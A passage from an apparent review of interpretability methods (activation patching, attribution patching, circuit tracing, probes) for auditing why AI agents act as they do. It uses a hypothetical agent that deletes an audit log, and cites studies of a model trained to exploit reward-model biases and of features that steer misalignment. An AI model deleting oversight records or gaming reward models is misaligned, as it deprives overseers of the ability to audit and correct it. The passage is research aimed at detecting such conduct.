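The average logit of the call marker was 25.11 on the prompts that led to text and 32.28 on those that led to a call, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector raised the lower average to 32.50, for a sufficiency score of 7.39 / 7.17 = 1.03. Subtracting it lowered the higher average to 24.80, for a necessity score of 1.04. Both scores are calculated like the recovery above, but with one logit instead of a difference between logits.

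Gong and colleagues then used the vector on prompts unlike those it came from.

| Setting | Calls stopped by subtracting the vector | Calls started by adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts held out for testing | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email (vector rescaled for each) | 100% | 100% |
| Customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Requests that imply a need for a tool but contain no command | 93.1% | not reported |

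τ²-Bench is a test of agents in long conversations. Here the contexts ran to between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of the decisions in these conversations, so the effect depends on the direction and not just on the size of the disturbance. But at this strength, nearly two thirds of the calls survived the subtraction. Across the seven models in the study, subtraction stopped between 37% and 97% of calls in such conversations, and addition started between 7.5% and 92%.

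On the coding pairs, subtracting the vector is a fair test of whether the signal is necessary, because it puts the activation roughly where the matching prompt would have put it. A real conversation has no matching prompt. If subtracting the vector stops a call there, this shows only that a push of this size against calling was enough to stop it, not that the call depended on this signal.

Gong and colleagues found that the "tool-call vector" mostly reflects the absence of a signal against calling a tool, although its name suggests a signal in favor of calling one. The text around the request, which describes the tools and the format for calling them, already makes a call likely. With neutral verbs such as "handle", the average probability of a call was 0.85, but with verbs like "explore" it fell to 0.004. Without the format instructions, it was close to zero even for neutral verbs.

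To trace the suppression, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate the computation of a network block rather than reconstruct their own input. In the layers where the vector forms, features more active on "explore" prompts contributed almost twice as much to the difference as those more active on "save" prompts. Switching off the five strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360, raised the rate of tool calls on these prompts from zero to 25.5%, so these five explain only part of the suppression.

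If an agent calls tools by default, there may be no internal signal in favour of a particular call, so an auditor may need to explain why nothing prevented it. Similarly, the agent might have deleted the audit log because a clean-up instruction made deletion the default and no signal was strong enough to exempt the log.

### Why a one-token choice suits the method

A model can make a choice that fits in one token in a single pass through the network. No random sampling occurs along the way, the investigator knows exactly where to measure, and changing one word can produce a matched prompt. A choice of tool can also take this form. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering between the average activations for two tools switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of held-out pairs across eight models.

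Activation patching is harder to apply to many agent decisions. If the agent in the audit-log case wrote "I will remove the large files" 300 tokens before its delete command, patching at the command may only show that the model was copying a decision it had already made. The investigator would have to go back to the reasoning, where many continuations are possible and, if the run is long, there is usually no clean baseline to compare them with.

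*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates research on the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" from research on how a model solves a general class of problems. The tool-call vector belongs to the second kind because it is an average over 300 pairs and describes a route by which many requests affect the choice. Patching a single pair does show that the model would have acted differently on that prompt with a different activation at layer 24. It doesn't show what in the prompt produced the activation or whether the call was sensible.

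An auditor can't assume that the general mechanism was decisive for a particular call in a real conversation. To find out, they would have to intervene on that conversation. In the τ²-Bench results for Qwen3-8B, the call still went ahead more often than not after such an intervention.

### Components that compensate

Ablation tests, which disable part of a network, can miss a cause because other parts compensate. In a standard example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a bottle of milk to someone. The model names the recipient, "Mary", with the help of attention heads, units that copy information from one token to another. When researchers ablate one of the heads that copy the name, backup heads do much of the copying instead.

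*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour in models recalling facts, and raises the question of whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates after ablation. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study was about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda say an effect of this size is usually still visible. Restoring tests also help, because they can detect a component that is sufficient by itself even if it has a backup.

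*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation across different models and on ordinary text, but described it as imperfect and noisy. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has a simpler explanation. They propose that the compensating parts already oppose the main signal in the intact model, rather than acting as backups, and that this opposition fades when an experimenter removes the signal.

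Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models by weakening the main signal in steps. A backup that switched on after damage should produce a sudden change at some point, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the weakening. Of 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded approximately linearly; 52 of these were counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the signal. The researchers had selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the sample was not random. If the pattern holds more widely, an investigator could measure compensation by varying the size of an intervention, instead of treating the compensation as noise.

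### States the model would not reach by itself

A patched activation combines parts of two runs, so it may be a state that no real prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that this happens with many kinds of intervention. Sometimes it is harmless because the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. But the patch can also produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that the model never normally uses.

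One defence is to check how unusual the altered states are. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), patched and steered activations stayed within the normal range of variation. The same interventions one token later disturbed the activations about as much but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption therefore probably did not cause the result, but an abnormal pathway at the earlier token still could have.

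Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether such checks can detect abnormal pathways. They added hidden pathways to four language models, designing these pathways to stay inactive on every test prompt and respond only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them. Distance from the nearest natural activation did not help identify these patches. On a task where the model chose "he" or "she", using distance to identify them worked less well than guessing, because they tended to lie closer to natural activations than the other patches did.

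Liu and Chen got better results from a test further along in the network. They forced later neurons back into the range seen on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, and more elaborate versions helped only in some cases. A clean result is therefore evidence against a hidden pathway, but doesn't rule one out.

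Results from adding the tool-call vector should be most reliable on the coding pairs, where it moves the model towards a state that a real prompt produces. In the τ²-Bench conversations, the vector raised the logit of the call marker by 19.42 on average, compared with 7.39 on the coding prompts, so it may have pushed the model beyond its usual states in those conversations. The 70% figure is therefore better evidence that the direction can start calls than that it normally does.

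### The subspace illusion

Researchers often patch a single direction within an activation, in the hope of isolating one piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can appear to find a cause in the wrong place. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

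y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit does the copying. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, and an experimenter patches in the value from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. This patch adds half the difference in h₁ + h₂ between the runs to each of the first two units. The difference is 4, so the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5.

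The patch changed the output exactly as replacing the input would have, but without changing the unit that carries the signal. It used the variation in a disconnected unit to activate a dormant one. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the first two units store x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the sentence about Mary and John. They trained a direction to shift the model's preference between the two names as much as possible. In one block of the network, patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction with no connection to the output, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference. By contrast, a direction trained on the residual stream, the running vector between layers, reduced the preference by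 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the removal test also rejects correct answers. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit is clearly correct, but it too has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit while lowering the second by half as much leaves the output unchanged. With this part removed, the patch from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since patching the suspect direction changed the model's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They regard such effects as facts about the network's structure rather than illusions.

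Their objection shows that the removal test can't settle the matter by itself. It does less to explain why one direction had a large effect in GPT-2 when patching the entire block had none. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the block might contain two real signals that cancel out, but they think this is unlikely, partly because they could find directions that appeared equally powerful even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They also argue that a consistent shift of nearly half the preference is large for one component, even if it rarely changes the answer.

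Liu and Chen's results suggest that the danger depends heavily on how researchers choose a direction. On the "he" or "she" task, when hidden pathways that drove neurons out of range were present during training, 81% to 100% of successful patches along trained directions relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, their test flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches. In an unmodified Qwen model, it flagged about 30% of successful patches on a grammar task when they excluded the directions the model most plausibly uses from the search.

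Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream and checking a direction's role with evidence other than its effect on the output. The tool-call vector is in the residual stream. It is also a plain average, not trained to maximise its effect, which makes this error less likely.

### Finding a cause and finding a place to intervene

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where patching locates a fact is a good place to edit it. They used facts that the model GPT-J had learned, such as which country a university is in. To locate a fact, they added random noise to the subject of the sentence until the model lost the answer, then restored clean activations a few layers at a time. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, and compared how well the edit worked with the patching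 result for that layer.

Across 652 facts, patching results were almost unrelated to editing success. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching result raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also tried other versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Even in the version closest to the patching experiment, patching results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

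Hase and colleagues suggest that locating information and finding the best place to change it are different problems, because an edit in one layer can override what other layers have contributed. They don't conclude that patching gives the wrong location for the information. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism. An edit of this kind is nearly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. Both studies used short factual sentences and models much smaller than today's, and for other behaviours the best place to edit may match the information's location more closely.

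In an audit, therefore, a successful repair doesn't confirm a diagnosis. Suppose engineers edit layer 6 and the agent starts archiving audit logs instead of deleting them. They may have a useful fix, but they still don't know whether layer 6 helped cause the original deletion.

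## Attribution: dividing a decision among its contributors

Patching tests one place in the network at a time, and the investigator has to choose where. Attribution instead starts from a particular output, such as the agent's preference for "delete" over "archive", and assigns shares of it to inputs, components or features. This makes it more relevant to a decision than a probe, which may detect information that didn't affect the output. But researchers calculate these shares without changing anything in the model, so each share is a hypothesis about what a change would do, and patching is the way to check it.

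### Splitting a logit into its parts

Direct logit attribution relies on the fact that each layer of a transformer adds to a running vector. The model computes the logit for each token by multiplying the last vector by a fixed list of weights for that token. Let u be the list for "delete" minus the list for "archive". The logit difference is then

LD = u · h_L = u · h₀ + u · F₁ + u · F₂ + … + u · F_L

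where h₀ is the starting vector, F_ℓ is what layer ℓ added and L is the number of layers. Each term is one layer's direct contribution, measured in logits. (Models also rescale the last vector before this step. Researchers hold the scaling factor at its value in the run, so that the sum still works.)

In the audit-log run, the logit difference was 3.0. Suppose the agent has 36 layers.

| Source (invented figures) | Direct contribution to the logit difference |
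|---|---|
| Starting vector and layers 1–20 | 0.5 |
| Layers 21–30 | 2.9 |
| Layers 31–36 | −0.4 |
| Total | 3.0 |

The split is exact and needs no second prompt, but it counts only what each layer adds directly to the output. In the patching example, swapping a single activation at layer 20 raised the logit difference by 3.0, although everything up to that layer contributes only 0.5 here. Both results can be right, because layers 21 to 30 may read "audit log" from the vector at layer 20 and write a preference for deletion into it. Direct attribution credits the layers that wrote the preference and gives almost no credit to the layers that supplied the information.

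A feature's direct contribution can also seem inconsistent with its apparent meaning. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, gave GPT-2 Small the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" was most active in texts where a larger year came next, so it looked like a detector for later dates. But its direct contributions favoured numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so for a war that began in 1790 it could promote 62, giving an end date of 1762. Goodfire suggests that the mismatch may arise because the calculation treats each feature in isolation, while features in the model interact.

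### Estimating many patches at once

An investigator could include indirect effects by patching every activation in turn. But each patch needs its own run, and *AtP* (2024) points out that a state-of-the-art model may have billions of places to test. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

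Let M be the output of interest, such as the logit difference. Let a be an activation in the run that the investigator would alter, and a + δ the activation that would replace it. The true effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Now imagine moving from a to a + δ in a straight line, with s going from 0 to 1. At each point, M changes at the rate ∇M(a + sδ) · δ, where the gradient ∇M lists how fast M rises with each number in the activation. Adding up these changes gives the exact effect:

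Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + sδ) · δ ds

If the rate stays the same all the way along, its value at the start is enough:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

This is the attribution patching score, the gradient times δ, the difference between the activations. The two ordinary runs give δ for every activation, and the backward pass gives every gradient. A score of 2 means the patch should raise the logit difference by about 2. Unlike direct contributions, the scores don't have to add up to the total, because a change at layer 10 may act through layer 20 and so be counted at both.

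*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) averages such scores over many pairs of prompts, which suits research on how a model performs a task. An auditor would care more about the score for the one prompt that led to the damage.

### When the gradient is zero

The estimate fails when the output has stopped responding to small changes. Suppose

output = min(1, a + b)

where a is the evidence from the file's name that it is an audit log, b is the evidence from its first lines, and the output is the strength of the push towards deletion, which can't exceed 1. Let a = b = 2. The sum is 4, well above the limit, so a small change to either number has no effect and both gradients are zero. Attribution patching therefore gives each a score of 0. Removing either one alone does in fact change nothing, since the other is enough to keep the output at 1. But removing both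 takes the output from 1 to 0, and the two scores add up to a prediction of no change.

The scores matched the effects of the separate removals only by coincidence. With a = 2 and b = 0, the gradient is still zero, but removing a takes the output from 1 to 0. An investigator who trusted the score would dismiss a, even though it is the only cause of the output.

Starting from the opposite end gives a different error. If both numbers start at zero, the gradient for each is 1, so the estimated effect of raising either one to 2 is 2, but the true effect is only 1.

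| Case: a = b = 2 | a alone | b alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing: estimated fall in output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing: true fall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding to zero: estimated rise | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Adding to zero: true rise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row shows a common remedy. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points along the line instead of taking it only at the start. With T points, the version in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) amounts to

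Δ ≈ δ · (1/T) Σᵢ ∇M(a + ((i − 0.5)/T) δ)

In the example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and the sum reaches the limit a quarter of the way along. The gradient for each number is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.25, and each number gets a share of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The shares correctly add up to 1. But removing the file name wouldn't reduce the push towards deletion at all, even though its share is half. When an outcome is overdetermined like this, no division into shares can replace a list of what would happen under each change.

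Saturation also occurs in attention heads. A head uses a score to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for each earlier token. When the weight is close to zero, a small change in the score barely changes it. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only after the score has changed by about log(1/α), or about 7 for a weight of 0.001. The gradient at the start barely reflects this later increase. The same paper found that taking the gradient halfway along the line was more accurate than taking it at the start at most of the places it tested inside the network.

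### How accurate the estimates are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution scores with real patches for 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to nine billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. The error was 15% to 22% on sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the contrasting prompt swapped the names. It was 42% to 69% on factual recall, but there they had replaced a word with a random token, which may disturb the model more than a natural change would.

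Attribution patching often ranks components more accurately than it estimates their individual effects. In GPT-2 Small, it found 19 of the 20 attention heads that mattered most for the Mary and John sentence. But it underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th when real patching ranked it seventh.

The leading error in the estimate is ½ δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Zhang and Wang show that this curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network rather than the component itself, which helps explain why earlier corrections based on the component alone did poorly. Their correction adds the missing term, which requires another backward pass. When they applied it in five smaller steps, the error on GPT-2 fell from 18% to 3%. They also divide the size of the missing term by the size of the original estimate to flag scores that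 need checking. The misranked head had a ratio of 1.32, far above their threshold of 0.3. Patching several components together adds interactions between them, which separate scores leave out, as in the example with a and b.

Attribution patching's errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, so a few real patches could correct much of it.

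Even a rough gradient can predict the effect of an intervention much better than a probe. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off single features in four combinations of model and sparse autoencoder. Where this had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe, fitted to the relation between the feature's activity and the model's output, predicted the direction correctly in only 17% to 35%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the probe, which read only the last token and so predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens.

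In one of their examples, the model Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a statistical search had ranked first barely changed this probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, and the gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but they also give a general argument. Two networks could produce identical activations and outputs on every prompt in a dataset and still respond differently when their activations are changed in a direction in which they never vary across those prompts. No statistic computed from the recorded activations and outputs could distinguish these networks, whereas a gradient is computed from the network itself.

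### OpenAI's search for features behind misaligned answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution to look for features (which they call latents) that cause bad behaviour. The first model they studied had learned, through additional training, to give inaccurate health information, and had become misaligned on other topics too. They collected 35 pairs of its answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt.

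Their sparse autoencoders typically have two million features, far too many to test one by one. For each feature i and each token t of the prompt, they computed

δ_{i,t} = −(g_t · d_i)((a_t − ā) · d_i)

where a_t is the activation, ā is the average activation over a large set of prompts, d_i is the feature's direction, and g_t is the gradient of the loss, which is lower the more likely the model is to give the answer in question. This is the first-order formula again, applied to resetting the feature to its average level. A positive score means that resetting it should make the answer less likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over the prompt, subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the misaligned one, and averaged the differences over the 35 pairs. The subtraction reduces the influence of features that support both answers equally. They kept the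 100 features with the largest differences.

They then tested these features by steering, suppressing each one in the misaligned model to see whether misalignment fell, and activating each one in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether it rose. GPT-5 graded the new answers. They report that "many" of the 100 features could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and they plot the individual effects but don't give a count. More of these features could steer a model, and their average effect was larger, than in a comparison set of 100 features chosen because their activity differed most between the misaligned and well-behaved models.

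A second experiment, using 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, gave similar results. The same feature came first in both rankings, and it was the strongest feature tested at producing either behaviour. Activating it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it produced aggressive and extreme language.

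These results support using attribution to choose candidates for testing. They don't give a success rate that an auditor could apply to another model or show that the provocative feature caused any particular original answer. Steering showed how the feature could affect newly sampled answers, and one of the two tests used a different model. For a specific answer, the natural follow-up would be to reset the feature on the original prompt and sample again to see whether similar answers become rarer.

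Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. A gradient can pick out a feature that would strongly promote an answer if it were active, while attribution also requires the feature's activity on the prompt to differ from its usual level. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) similarly requires causal evidence. It treats changes in a feature's activity after training as "only correlational", and keeps a feature only if steering with it can both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

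### Tracing one prompt through a replacement model

The scores above credit each feature separately but don't show how one leads to another. An attribution graph tries to show the whole chain for a single prompt and output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one as follows.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLP blocks gives the replacement model.
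2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its scaling factors and the gap between each real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation.
3. They adjust the replacement model for this prompt by fixing the attention weights and scaling factors at the recorded values and adding the gaps back as error terms.
4. They draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight a_s × w, where a_s is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
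5. They remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, and group similar features by hand.

The error terms guarantee that, after step 3, the adjusted model produces exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. An error term also has no edges leading into it, so an explanation cannot be traced back past one. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

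Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to the answer "Austin", alongside a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". They then suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, which weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, as expected from the graph. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

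The swap is strong evidence because it changed the answer in the specific way the graph predicted. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another in these experiments almost has to match the graph, because both come from the same calculation. The informative results are the effects further along, especially those on the output. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

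### How much the graphs cover

The most demanding test is to run the replacement model without error terms or recorded attention weights. The replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took these prompts from ordinary text and excluded easy predictions by keeping only cases where the original model was right with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's version for GPT-2 Small reached 59% token accuracy.

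Removing minor nodes typically made the graphs ten times smaller while reducing the behaviour they explained by only 20%. The graphs also predicted the effects of interventions fairly well. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. But when the researchers disturbed the original model and the adjusted replacement in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later and increasingly different in the layers after that, so long chains in a graph need more checking than short ones.

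Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is subjective, and their prompts were much shorter than an agent's trajectory.

Two of the gaps matter especially for agents. Because the method takes the attention weights as given, it can't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt and not another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a "B" in the prompt but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Similarly, a graph might trace the deletion to the audit log's name without showing why the agent had picked that file from the list.

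The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. If a decision depends on the absence of a signal, as in the tool-call experiments, the most important feature may be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues can find such features by comparing prompts, but they need some idea of what to compare.

A small share of the credit doesn't mean a small effect on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The attribution graph showed only a weak path from the features for reward-model biases and stronger paths from ordinary cooking features, as if naming chocolate had simply become a habit. Yet pushing the bias features below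 zero changed the answer to "vegetables". Pushing features below zero is a stronger change than switching them off, so the result doesn't prove that the model would have left out the chocolate if the bias features had been inactive, but it does show that the weak path was worth testing.

Attribution graphs have become easier to make since then. The open-source library *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) builds them and runs the interventions for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic tried them in its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because it could easily miss the computation that matters. A graph for the delete command with no feature related to avoiding oversight would therefore be only slight evidence that the agent had no such motive.

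## When represented information controls an action and when it does not

A representation causally controls an action if changing the representation reliably changes the action in the predicted way. Some representations are easy to detect, but changing them hardly affects behaviour, while changing others can raise or lower the rate at which a model resorts to blackmail.

### An agent that needs a key

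Okcu and colleagues compared what an agent encoded with what it did, in a grid world like the one Arghal and colleagues used. The agent, again GPT-OSS-20B, had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal in a fixed 9 × 9 grid. The prompt again showed the whole grid at every step, and now also showed whether the agent had the key. The researchers recorded 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions.

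To judge whether a move fitted the agent's beliefs and preferences, the researchers first estimated both. They used probes to estimate the beliefs, giving a probability for each combination of the agent's square, the key and the door. For the preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from observed choices to the values that would best explain them. This method gave every state a value, fitted so that the agent's moves tended to lead to states with high values. They did this twice, once with activations from the end of the prompt and once with activations from the end of the reasoning. For the end of the prompt, they also forced the model to choose a move without reasoning.

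Let Q(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and let E be the average over states, weighted by the decoded belief. The expected regret of the chosen action a is

Δ = E[max_a′ Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

This compares the chosen action with the best action in each state the agent might be in. Okcu and colleagues split it into two parts, Δ = R + I, where

R = max_a′ E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

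I = E[max_a′ Q(s, a′)] − max_a′ E[Q(s, a′)]

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the best single action under its uncertain belief. I is the value of perfect information, the amount the agent could gain by learning the true state before acting. This amount doesn't depend on which action the agent chose.

Suppose the decoded belief puts the agent on square A with probability 0.8 and on square B with probability 0.2, and only two moves are worth considering.

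| Move (invented values) | Value from A | Value from B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0 |
| Right | 4 | 8 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 |

The agent moves right. If it had known its square, it would have gone up from A and right from B, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. The regret is 9.6 − 4.8 = 4.8, which is the sum of R and I. R is 8.0 − 4.8 = 3.2, because going up had the higher expected value, and I is 9.6 − 8.0 = 1.6. If the agent had gone up, R would have been zero and the regret would have been only the 1.6 due to uncertainty.

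### What changed after reasoning

| Average over all 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the decoded belief had higher entropy, meaning it was more spread out, and the probes were less accurate. On states outside their training data, the probes predicted the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. Their top prediction was within one step of the true square 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without giving the agent a more precise picture of its surroundings.

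The fall in R is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a more spread-out decoded belief tends to lower R by itself. If the decoded belief in the example above were 50% for each square, with the same values and the same move to the right, going up would be worth 5 and going right would be worth 6, so moving right would be the best bet. R would drop from 3.2 to 0 and I would rise from 1.6 to 3, although the agent did nothing differently. The researchers also report results for the 2,465 decisions on which every probe was right, but the decoded belief became more spread out in those decisions too.

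Another weakness is that the estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If the estimated preferences barely predict what the agent does, many of its moves will look inconsistent with them, so part of the gap before reasoning may be an error in the estimate rather than a failure of the agent. Okcu and colleagues say that their measures don't identify the cause of each failure.

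Some of their other results are more direct evidence about whether the agent had information it failed to use. In another experiment, on a four-room grid, they fitted the value model to the same activations twice, once to predict the agent's own moves and once to predict the optimal ones. It predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves and 96.0% of the optimal moves. The activations evidently held enough information for the value model to find a good move, though optimal moves are also easier to learn because they follow a simpler rule than the agent's. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. Three cases is a small sample, and the query may have prompted the agent to work out something it hadn't considered when it moved.

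The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced a choice. The average probability of the agent's final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. In a smaller sample, they asked at each sentence about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of these cases. All six stayed right in 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one. Most changes of preference therefore didn't involve correcting these basic facts. The agent could still have changed its estimate of the route to the goal, which the questions didn't cover.

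### Changing the text and changing the activations

To test what could redirect the agent, Okcu and colleagues first combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When forced to choose, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt.

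The researchers could often change the model's top choice by appending one sentence, a remark that, on checking the grid again, the correct move was its current second choice. This made the second choice the top choice in every case where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the top choice in only 9.6% of cases. The effect is large, but the remark specified which move to choose, and the model had to choose immediately. It might have rejected the suggestion if it could have kept reasoning.

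Editing the activations had much less effect. The edits covered up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing a low-dimensional part of the activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing all the activations at those tokens, at the best layer tested, changed the move in 25.0% of cases and produced the intended one in 20.8%. About five in six of the changed moves therefore matched the intended one, compared with the third or so expected by chance if the swap had only disrupted the model. This suggests that the activations probably carried some information about which move to make.

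This comparison between text and activations is uneven. An added sentence affects every layer, while the swap replaced activations at one layer and at most 12 tokens. The typical reasoning trace had 1,480 tokens, and the model could still draw on the earlier tokens.

The researchers also tried to control something different from what they had decoded. Their readout predicted how decisive the agent was, but not which move it would make. Its rank correlation with decisiveness was 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline that knew the length of the reasoning. A representation of being nearly decided could be important without being related to left or right, so the 3.6% doesn't show that a clearly decoded choice lacked control.

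### Three signals that were easier to read than to steer with

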